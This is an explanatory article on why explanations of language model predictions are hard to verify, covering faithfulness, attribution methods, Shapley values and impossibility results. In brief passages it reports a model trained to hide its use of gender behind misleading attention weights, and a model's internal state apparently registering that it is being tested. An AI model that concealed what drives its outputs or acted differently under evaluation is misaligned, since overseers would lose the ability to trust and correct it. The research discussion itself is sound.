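# Why explanations of language model predictions are hard to verify

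## How language models use context, and what it means to explain a prediction

A language model is a computer program that takes the text so far, called its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A chatbot produces a reply by repeating this step, adding each chosen token to the context. Explaining a prediction means telling a person, in terms they can follow, why the model gave the output it did. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no accepted standard for judging which ones describe the model correctly.

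### From prompt to prediction

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The example comes from work by Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig, and Madsen reproduces it in *New faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design that most later language models share. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in full, and an outline follows.

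The model first replaces each of the six words (suppose each is one token) with a vector, the list of learned numbers for that token. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this stage "from" has the same vector as it would in "a letter from home", so the vector carries no information about barking. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that stops at this step. It could predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it could learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

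The rest of the sentence comes in through attention, the operation that moves information between positions. For position i, one attention head (each layer has several, working side by side) computes

x′(i) = x(i) + Σ a(i, j) · x(j)W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

where x(j) is the vector at position j, W is a table of learned numbers, and the attention weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to one. The model computes these weights afresh for each text, by comparing the vector at i with the vector at each j. So the text itself settles both what moves and how much of it. At "from", a head can bring in something from "dog" and something from "stop". A feed-forward block follows, which transforms the vector at each position separately and, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes, takes nothing from the other positions.

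An attention block and a feed-forward block together make one layer, and a transformer stacks many layers (GPT-3 has 96). Stacking makes influence harder to trace because the vectors mix information from different words. After the first layer, the vector at "dog" already contains information from "stop" and "the", so a second-layer head that draws on that position picks up a mixture. Ferrando and colleagues expand a simplified transformer, with two layers of one head each, into four routes from input to output: one that bypasses both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both. Each further layer doubles the number of routes, so 32 such layers would give more than four billion, before adding the other heads and the feed-forward blocks.

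Attention only runs backwards, from a position to itself and earlier ones. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, and the model takes its prediction from there. It multiplies the final vector h at that position by a learned vector w(y) for each possible next token y:

logit(y) = h · w(y)

A logit is a raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "barking", "crying" and "walking" were the only candidates, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 71, 26 and 3.5 per cent.

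### One word, different activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, whereas its weights are learned numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The same word can therefore produce different activations in different contexts. *ICA Lens* (2026) follows four uses of "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2 Small, two of them financial and two about the edge of a river. All four start as identical vectors, whose strongest component relates to banks and mortgages. In later layers, the vectors begin to differ, based only on the words to the left of each use.

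Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, measured the effect in BERT. This transformer also uses words to the right, though in the sentences they tested, the verb that determines the meaning of "bank" comes before it. They took the top-layer vector for "bank" in three sentences and compared it with the vectors for four other words, each in the neutral frame "She sees the ...". They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

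| "Bank" compared with | She sees the bank. | She swims toward the bank. | She deposits it at the bank. |
|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The vector for "bank" moves towards "shore" when the sentence mentions swimming, and back towards "cash machine" when it mentions depositing. GPT-2 behaved much the same on this word. It did worse on "lead", where its vector stayed close to the sense of being ahead even in "She lifted the lead." Lake and Murphy also caution that a vector can move towards the right meaning without representing that meaning in any detail.

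A prediction is context-dependent when the effect of one part of the input depends on the other parts. Deleting "bank" removes a riverside from the sentence about swimming but a financial institution from the sentence about depositing. Similarly, "dog" makes "barking" a natural continuation of "Can you stop the dog from", but not of "Can you protect the dog from", where something like "harm" fits better. How much "dog" contributes therefore can't be determined without specifying the rest of the sentence, and this causes much of the difficulty with explanations.

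### Why having every number is not enough

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can rerun a prediction and print every activation. For the six-token prompt in a model of Gaperon's size, the output vectors of the 32 layers alone contain 786,432 unlabeled numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare working out what a model computes to recovering readable source code from the compiled binary of a complicated program.

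Training is part of the reason. Developers adjust the weights to make the next token in the training text more probable, and the objective rewards nothing else. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that most explanation methods are weak because they assume the model has meaningful parts, which training does not require. They have an interest in this diagnosis because they build models designed to have such parts, but their point about the objective is hard to dispute.

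There is also a mathematical reason not to expect any single number in the vectors passed between layers to mean something by itself. These vectors have no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate all of them, and rotate every weight matrix that touches them to match, and the model would behave exactly the same even though the individual numbers had changed. This argument doesn't apply inside the feed-forward blocks, which apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and Ferrando and colleagues think individual numbers there are more likely to mean something. But Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many of these feed-forward numbers as the vector between layers has places, and information from all of them has to pass through that vector.

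Even a sensible summary of a model's activations can mislead. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three models, from GPT-2 Small up to Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. The vectors for the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then drew partly together again, but the predictions differed most at the very end. Swapping activations between the two cases showed that the small differences remaining in the late layers determined the output. Someone who looked only at late-layer similarity would have wrongly concluded that the model was losing the distinction between the meanings.

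The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added to it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to split a logit into contributions from each layer, treating the rescaling that transformers apply between steps as fixed. The split accurately shows how much a given attention head added to the score for "barking", but not why it added that amount, since the head's output was itself a function of the whole prompt.

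### Four kinds of explanation

Input attributions give each token a score for its share in the output, which an interface can display as highlighting. One way to get the scores is to remove a token and see how the output changes. In an illustration from Madsen's slides, a classifier rates a short film review 94 per cent likely to be positive; hiding one word lowers this to 90, and hiding another lowers it to 40. Other methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's vector, or average over many combinations of tokens, as Shapley values do. How well the scores explain a prediction depends on the question. Yin and Neubig found that standard methods often rate the last token before the prediction as the most influential. In the dog prompt, that token is "from". This is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb in "-ing", but it does not explain why the model predicted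 "barking" rather than "crying", which is probably what the person asking wanted to know.

Researchers who study internal activations look for parts of the model that a person can name. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as verb tense, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each item represents something recognisable. Researchers who study circuits try to trace how particular attention heads and feed-forward blocks together produce a behaviour.

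A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. A chatbot asked why it wrote "barking" may reply that barking is what people usually want dogs to stop doing. This reply is sensible, but the model produces it by the same process of next-token prediction, from a context that now includes the question. Nothing in the architecture ensures that the reply describes the computation that produced "barking".

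A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Unlike a self-explanation, this reasoning is already in the context when the model produces the answer, so the model can attend to it and the text can influence the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so in a given case, and whether its influence is decisive.

### Post-hoc and built-in interpretability

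Researchers divide explanations into post-hoc and built-in, but they define the terms differently. Lyu and colleagues call an explanation post-hoc if it comes after the prediction, usually from an outside method, and built-in if it arrives together with the prediction. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation post-hoc if the model was not trained to make that explanation valid. The choice of definition matters for chain of thought, which comes before the answer but is classed as post-hoc by Madsen and colleagues and by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research. Training seems the better criterion for anyone who cares whether an explanation is true, since appearing before the answer does not make it accurate. Developers now train models to reason at length, but this does not help if they reward the right answer and not a correct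 account of how the model reached it.

A model can be built to be interpretable in a strict sense or a looser one. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve the term "interpretable model" for systems whose whole logic is explicit and small enough to follow, such as a decision tree, where every step is a rule that a person can read. They add that many modern models, including language models, have no known version of this kind. Madsen and colleagues use a looser standard. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a transformer with an extra stage before the output that splits each logit into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. They claim to guarantee certain kinds of explanation, but do not claim that a person could understand the model as a whole.

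### Right, convincing, or true of the model

People who read an explanation tend to confuse three questions: whether the answer is right, whether the explanation convinces them, and whether it describes what the model did. The second question is about plausibility, and the third is about faithfulness.

Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate faithful explanations from convincing ones. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to any reader. A list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, presented as an explanation of the model, would convince everybody but have nothing to do with the model. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model's answer is correct. When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation has to describe how it went wrong, which may make for strange reading. If the highlighting on a film review falls on "the"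 and "a" and skips "awesome", a reader cannot tell by looking whether the method failed or the model relied on those words because of some accident in its training data.

An explanation that is convincing but false is dangerous. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and others, who trained a model to give very little attention weight to words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. A user who treated the attention weights as an explanation would have seen no sign that the model used gender, and might well have thought it safe to deploy.

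Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods at work. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet 26 of the 34 reported that the methods had helped them. Some of that help was surely real, but a convincing false explanation would also have seemed helpful. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

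## What makes an explanation faithful, and why there is no reference to check it against

Nobody has the true explanation of a language model's answer, so we can't check an explanation in the simplest way, by comparing it with the true one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgment can't replace this comparison, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already know that reasoning and wouldn't need the explanation.

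The usual remedy in machine learning is to collect correct examples and train on them, but the same gap prevents that here. Researchers have trained text generators on explanations that people wrote. These generators learn to write what a person would have written, and nothing in the training makes their output depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

This is an argument against judging explanations by inspection, but people can still experiment on a model they can't see through, just as someone who knows nothing about engines can test whether a car starts without its battery. The experiment must not depend on people's views about what a good explanation looks like. Jacovi and Goldberg also want it not to depend on the correct answers to the task. A test that rewards a method for highlighting words that support the right answer will penalise it for accurately reporting how the model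 reached a wrong one.

Human highlights seem to be a poor guide to faithfulness in practice. *ICE* (2026) tested this on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that decide how the two sentences relate. For GPT-2 and models from DeepSeek and Mistral, it compared how closely an explanation matched those marks with how it scored on a faithfulness test that alters the input. The correlation had an absolute value below 0.04 for every model. Tests that alter the input have problems too, so some of this may be noise in the score, but the result does not support using human agreement as a measure of faithfulness.

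### An explanation that helps people and is false

One could instead judge explanations by their results. If people make better decisions with highlighting than without it, the highlighting must contain something true about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that an explanation can help people judge a model's answers without being faithful. The system colours the words that supposedly mattered to the model, but it picks content words at random when the answer is right and punctuation marks at random when the answer is wrong. Users who see "refund" and "delivery" coloured find the explanation sensible and accept the answer, while users who see two commas and a full stop coloured become suspicious and reject it. People would judge answers very well with this system, although the colours have no connection to how the model reached its answers.

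The case is artificial, since a system that could detect the model's errors could just display a warning. But even without error detection, users' decisions will improve if explanations tend to look more sensible when the answer is right. This could easily happen, for example, if an unusual input produces both a strange heat map and a wrong answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues nevertheless want researchers to measure whether explanations improve people's performance at specific tasks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because it depends on what the explanation is for. The invented heat map would serve someone who only has to decide whether to accept an answer, and Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that faithfulness may be unnecessary there. Jacovi and Goldberg have in mind a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects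 the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be worse for that judge than no explanation.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

When researchers can't compare an explanation with the true one, they test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg grouped these tests by their underlying assumptions, of which they found three. They described the assumptions but did not defend them, and Lyu and colleagues later raised objections to all three.

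The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues give sorting algorithms as a counterexample. Insertion sort builds an ordered list by putting one item at a time in its place, whereas merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and combines them. The two algorithms work differently but return the same result for every list of numbers.

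This undermines any test that counts a method as unfaithful for giving different explanations of two models with identical outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter, for example, trained models to mimic another model's predictions while yielding different explanations. Under the model assumption, such a pair proves the explanation method unfaithful. Without the assumption, the two models may work differently, and a faithful method should then explain them differently.

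Only half of the assumption is wrong, though. Models that reason identically make identical predictions, so an explanation that implies different decisions from the model's own must be wrong somewhere. Researchers can still test for this. If the explanation is a list of rules, they can run the rules and count how often they match the model. Otherwise, a person or a second model can try to predict the decisions from the explanation. Lyu and colleagues recommend this kind of test but warn that explanations can leak the answer. For example, when the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" in an explanation tends to give the answer away. An explanation that consisted of the answer alone would score very well on this test.

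The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use it to test the robustness of explanation methods by changing an input slightly and confirming that the output stays the same. If the explanation changes, they count that against the method.

Lyu and colleagues reply with the example of two cat pictures that differ only in fur length. A model may label both as cats with equal confidence while relying on body shape in one and ear shape in the other. They also cite experiments by Ju and others in which text models gave the same label to sentences of similar meaning but reasoned differently about them. So when an explanation changes between similar inputs, a tester can't tell whether the explanation method or the model's reasoning is unstable. Stable explanations are still desirable because people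 can follow them more easily, but that reason is separate from faithfulness.

Robustness tests are even harder for text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. "Film" and "movie" mean nearly the same thing to a reader, but the model may not treat them alike. Researchers can instead add a little noise to a word's vector, but the result may not correspond to any word.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Highlighting depends on this assumption, since a list with one score per word can't represent joint effects. The common erasure tests also depend on it. They measure how far a prediction falls when a researcher removes the top-scoring words (comprehensiveness) or keeps only those words (sufficiency). Every context-dependent prediction is a counterexample to the assumption, because a fall in the prediction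 can't be attributed to any one word alone.

Lyu and colleagues make a more basic objection, that erasure tests use one explanation method to evaluate another. When the number of words is limited, a widely used erasure score reduces to removing one word at a time and recording the effect, which is itself a way of producing highlights. The score then measures how closely other methods resemble that one.

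Some tests avoid these assumptions. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, think it reasonable to expect a model's explanations to change when researchers replace its weights with random numbers. But passing this test is only a necessary condition, so a method that passes may still be unfaithful in some way that nobody has tested. Researchers can also alter a model or its training data so that they know the right explanation in advance, though a method that succeeds there may fail on an ordinary model.

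### Faithfulness by degree

By 2020, researchers had shown many explanation methods to be unfaithful, usually by finding a model or input on which the method failed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive, and compared a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn. An explanation that a person can read is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and must differ from the computation somewhere. Researchers who look for counterexamples will therefore always find them.

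They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, and where. A method might be adequate for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. It might work only for a group of similar inputs, or even for a single decision. A hospital or court needs to know whether the method works for its own cases, but doesn't need it to be faithful everywhere.

This is a sensible reply, but Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to construct a scale for grading faithfulness. Six years later, there are many scales, and they often disagree. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained models to do better on one measure of the faithfulness of chains of thought and found that other measures did not consistently improve. If all the measures tracked one underlying quantity, we would expect the gains to carry over. The result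 doesn't prove that the measures concern different things, because training can also exploit quirks of a particular measure, but Sun concludes that researchers should report several of them together and not treat them as interchangeable.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues offer a sharper definition that drops the phrase "reasoning process" altogether. They call an attribution faithful relative to a chosen set of interventions and a chosen tolerance. It has to satisfy agreement, meaning that its scores predict what each intervention does to the output, and validity, meaning that the model's training prepared it for interventions of that kind. They write agreement as

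|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the change in the output's logit when someone carries out the intervention, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implies, and ξ is the tolerance.

The prompt "Can you stop the dog from" will do as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose that the logit for "barking" is 3, and that a highlighting method gives "dog" a score of 2 and "stop" a score of 0.4. These scores mean that the logit should fall by 2 without "dog" and by 0.4 without "stop". Set the tolerance at 0.5. A researcher replaces "dog" with a blank, and the logit falls to 1.3:

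|−1.7 − (−2)| = 0.3, which is within the tolerance.

The researcher restores "dog" and blanks out "stop", and the logit falls to 1.8:

|−1.2 − (−0.4)| = 0.8, which is not.

At this tolerance, the highlighting is faithful for "dog" but not for "stop". At a tolerance of 1, it would be faithful for both. The definition therefore lets us grade faithfulness in the way Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, provided that anyone who claims faithfulness states the tolerance and the interventions.

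If the model is GPT-2, the highlighting fails on validity however close the numbers are. GPT-2 was trained on complete text, so a prompt with a blank in it is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. The logit may fall mostly because the blank is unusual, which has little to do with dogs. BERT is a better candidate because it was trained to fill in blanks. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on text with missing words so that prompts with blanks would be in distribution.

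The choice of interventions determines what a test can show about an explanation. Insertion sort and merge sort give the same output for every input, so changing the input cannot distinguish them, but swapping two numbers halfway through the run could. Similarly, an explanation can predict the effect of every change to a model's input without showing how the model computes its output. To learn that, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal computation.

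The way a score is defined can also guarantee that the predicted and observed changes agree. Madsen and colleagues stipulate that a researcher should work out the predicted change without running the model on the altered input. Yet they define a token's score as the drop in the logit when a baseline replaces that token, and measuring that drop requires running the model on the altered input. For single tokens, the prediction and the observation are therefore the same number. The inequality is a real test only for interventions that weren't used to compute the scores, such as blanking out "dog" and "stop" together.

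### When the numbers are right and the label is wrong

An explanation in terms of concepts consists of a variable inside the model and a description that people read. Comparing the predicted effect of changing the variable with the actual effect tests only the variable. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Turning the variable down changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount, so the explanation passes this test even though the description leaves out gender's role.

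They deal with this by setting separate conditions for what they call semantic faithfulness. The description must fit what the variable encodes, and the named variables must together account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported. To check the description, they ask whether people independently recognise the concept from evidence characteristic of the variable. This brings human judgement back into the test, but it is more defensible than asking people to rate explanations, because they compare a label with evidence in front of them. However, people who see only words about football and tennis will not notice that the variable encodes gender.

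Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find a similar gap in a method that describes activations in ordinary English. One network turns an activation vector into a short description, another rebuilds the vector from the description, and the developers train the pair on a score for how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second network may be able to rebuild the vector from the list of words alone. If the claim about bad news were then replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording shifted the rebuilt vector, because the score doesn't measure whether the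 claim is true.

Šekrst and Geld prefer interventions because rival accounts of what a state does usually predict different effects. Still, several labels can be consistent with the same result. The method's developers reported that some descriptions indicated that a model believed it was being tested. When they made the prompts more realistic, this measure of suspicion changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way. The intervention showed that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it did not show that this is a belief.

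### How researchers check explanations in practice

Madsen and colleagues are unusual in offering a formal definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from six editions of three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classed 77 per cent of the papers as mainly proposing a new method and 56 per cent as claiming to test faithfulness. Only 11 per cent claimed to contain a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. So at least 45 per cent claimed to test whether explanations are faithful without formally defining what an explanation should achieve.

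These figures describe what papers claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't use the language model to judge the quality of the papers' tests. They checked its answers to 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent), which is compatible with a true agreement rate of anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. This uncertainty matters most for the rarest findings. If the errors were spread evenly across the questions, the number of papers misclassified on the question about definitions would be about the same as the number counted as having a definition.

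Only about a quarter of the 617 papers demonstrated an application to language processing, compared with 46 per cent for computer vision, so Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis on 108 papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a language-processing conference. Nearly the same share as before, 55 per cent, claimed to test faithfulness, and under 4 per cent had a formal definition.

Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The most common check, also reported by 44.1 per cent, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this measures plausibility. About a third used a quantitative measure. Eight had made no check, and five of them expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their own expectations, which is the confusion Jacovi and Goldberg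 warned about. Respondents chose their methods more often because they were easy to use (53 per cent) than because rigorous research supported them (29 per cent). Since 24 of the 34 worked in universities, the survey is weak evidence about what happens in companies.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. They consider three objections, including that the existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on and should be replaced. They reply that they want a framework for judging future methods, which doesn't require theorems about the present ones. Another objection is that practitioners need help now, and quick experiments provide it sooner than foundational work, which may take years. Their answer, that good foundations pay off in the long run, is rather weak and won't satisfy someone who has to fix a faulty model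 this month.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think it unlikely that explanation methods will improve the way deep learning did, with engineers finding what worked long before anyone had a theory of it. Their reason is that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, such as the number of images a classifier got right, and explanation research has no comparable measure. An agreed set of interventions could provide one, but only for explanations specific enough to predict what the interventions will do.

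## Why a word's contribution depends on the other words

A word's highlighting score predicts how much removing that word should lower the model's output. One score per word also implies what removing several words should do, but a model that uses context will often respond differently. Calculating the scores more carefully doesn't fix this, because sound methods can give one word scores with opposite signs, and there are mathematical limits on what a reader can learn from any such list of scores.

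### Three ways to score a word

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. For text, the inputs are the numbers in each token's vector, and researchers usually condense the result into one score per token. Gradients take little compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the model produce them for every token. Madsen and colleagues object that people who look at highlighted words usually care about a large change, such as removing a word. The gradient is a good guide to a large change only if the output changes at a steady rate throughout, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

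LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, deletes random selections of words and runs the model on each altered text. It then fits a linear model to the results, usually giving more weight to texts close to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine that the words of a text arrive one by one in random order, and credit each word with the change in the output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

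φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over all sets S of words that leave out i

Here n is the number of words, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of words, so the widely used SHAP methods estimate the values from a sample.

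People naturally read the scores from all three methods as amounts that add up. This is explicit in LIME, which fits a linear model and so represents the prediction as a sum, but with the other two methods it's a habit of interpretation.

### "Not bad"

Even in a two-word text, one word's contribution can depend on the other. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of short texts, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism. It gives 0 to an empty text, −1 to "not", −3 to "bad" and +1 to "not bad".

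One method removes each word in turn and credits it with the resulting drop in score. Removing "bad" lowers the score from 1 to −1, so "bad" gets +2. Removing "not" lowers it from 1 to −3, so "not" gets +4. These credits sum to 6, although the full text scores only 1 more than the empty text.

Each word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding "bad" first changes the score from 0 to −3, and adding it after "not" changes the score from −1 to 1. The average of −3 and +2 is −0.5. In the same way, the value for "not" is the average of −1 and +4, which is 1.5. The two values sum to 1, the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty one.

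The removal score counts "bad" as praise and the Shapley value counts it as criticism, and both are correct by their own definitions. The removal score measures the effect of "bad" in this text, where it follows "not". The Shapley value averages that effect with the effect "bad" would have if "not" were missing. Removal scores suit deciding which word to cut from a review, while Shapley values suit dividing the total between the words without counting anything twice. No single number can show whether the model treats "bad" as a negative word, because the model treats it as negative alone and as positive after "not".

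The table shows the score each method implies for each of the four texts if we treat its numbers as additive. With removal scores, we start from the full text's score and subtract the numbers for the missing words, while with Shapley values we start from the empty text's score and add the numbers for the words present. The last column shows the additive model with the smallest total squared error, which LIME would find if it weighted all four texts equally and applied no other constraints.

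| Text | Model's score | Implied by removal scores | Implied by Shapley values | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.25 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| "bad" | −3 | −3 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| (empty) | 0 | −5 | 0 | −1.25 |

The removal scores correctly predict the effect of deleting either word alone but are far off for deleting both. The Shapley values match the model's scores for the full text and the empty text, but not for the two texts with one word deleted. Even the best fit misses each of the four scores by 1.25 and accounts for only 29 per cent of their variation.

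To compute gradients, we need scores for words that are partly present. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "not" and "bad", and let the score be −a − 3b + 5ab, which matches the scores of all four texts. At the full text, the gradient is 4 for "not" and 2 for "bad", the same as the removal scores. Integrated Gradients, a popular variant, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. With the empty text as the baseline, it gives 1.5 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values. These results match because my formula is linear in each variable, and they aren't guaranteed to match in a real network.

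A network's score might barely change when a word's vector changes slightly, but drop sharply when the vector changes more. The gradient for that word would then be close to zero, even though removing the word reverses the answer.

### Why transformers do not add up

A word's contribution can depend on the other words even without negation. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer cannot be additive, except in trivial cases. They define an additive model as one that gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and outputs the sum of the weights plus a constant.

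The proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it draws on, and the weights sum to one. When all the tokens are the same, all the vectors are the same. Two copies get a weight of a half each and three get a third each, so the average is the same vector every time. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input and produces the same output whether the text contains one "perfect" or twenty. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 adds 1.5 for every copy, so no setting of the transformer's parameters can reproduce it.

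Adding attention heads doesn't help, because no head can detect the number of copies. Adding layers doesn't help either, because every position again holds the same vector after the first layer, and the same argument applies to the next. The only additive functions this argument doesn't rule out are constants and functions of the first token alone.

The simplified transformer has no positional encoding, the information about word order that real models add to their token vectors. It also lacks the special token that BERT normally has at the start of the text. With that token, the average would shift a little with each extra "perfect", so the proof doesn't cover that case. Leemann and colleagues argue that positional encoding makes little practical difference, because the later parts of the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and there are vastly more possible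 texts than a network of normal size can handle. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof, and a model could be nearly additive on ordinary text without being exactly additive on all text.

LIME and SHAP explain one text at a time, so they need the model to be roughly additive only for variations on that text. A model can be close to additive there without being additive overall, which is another reason the theorem doesn't settle whether highlighting works. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model is close enough.

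Leemann and colleagues ran experiments on unmodified models. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary and chose the labels so that each word contributed a fixed amount to the log odds (the logit of one class minus the logit of the other). They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts, then tested them on texts that only repeated the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs hardly changed with the number of repetitions, however many layers they had, whereas a plain two-layer network without attention learned the additive rule well. When the researchers applied SHAP to BERT and GPT-2, it overestimated the word's true weight of 1.5 in short texts and underestimated it in long ones. This is a harsh test, because such texts would almost never occur in the training data, but the plain network still did well on it.

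### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a weighted average, as in attention itself. Their method, SLALOM, gives each token a value v and an importance s, and models the output as

F = Σ α(i) · v(i), where α(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

A token's value is the output it would produce alone, and its importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present. A single score can't represent both. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it would push the output towards praise on its own, but almost any other word would override it.

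To test the method on real reviews, the researchers deleted up to ten random tokens and compared the predicted change in the output with the actual change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 per cent lower than that of the next-best method. This result is for the more accurate of SLALOM's two versions, which fits the scores to altered copies of the text being explained. With 5,000 runs of the model per explanation, it took 3.8 seconds, about the same as LIME (3.9) and much less than SHAP (11.6), though gradients took a hundredth of a second. SLALOM and SHAP did equally well on a standard test that measures only how well a method ranks the tokens, so the second score helps mainly with predicting how much the output changes.

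This accuracy requires the reader to interpret two numbers together, one of which means something only in comparison with the other tokens. SLALOM also can't represent "not bad". A weighted average of −1 and −3 must lie between them, so no choice of importances can produce +1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method scores individual tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. It corrects for the way attention dilutes each word among the others, but it doesn't capture negation.

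### What users cannot infer from the scores

Some users will not care whether the scores add up, as long as they show how the model would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied this use in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties that researchers have generally considered desirable.

A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. The Shapley values for "not bad" sum to 1, so they are complete, but the removal scores are not. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives every feature the score that feature would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

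The theorem also requires a moderately rich model class. However a model behaves near the input, the class must contain models that behave the same way there but follow various bent lines further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Finally, the baseline must include some inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and an all-black image normally satisfies this requirement.

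Under these conditions, a feature's score does not constrain how the model behaves near the input. Suppose there is one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 2 for both models. But at the input, one model's output may be increasing, while the other's has already risen above 2 and is now decreasing. A user who takes the score to mean "more of this feature raises the output" will be right about the first model and wrong about the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any combination of score and local behaviour.

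A user may have to decide between two hypotheses about a model, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. If the user's rule recognises every rising model at least 80 per cent of the time, there is a falling model that it also calls rising at least 80 per cent of the time. Without further assumptions, then, nobody can show that the user is doing better than guessing with a biased coin.

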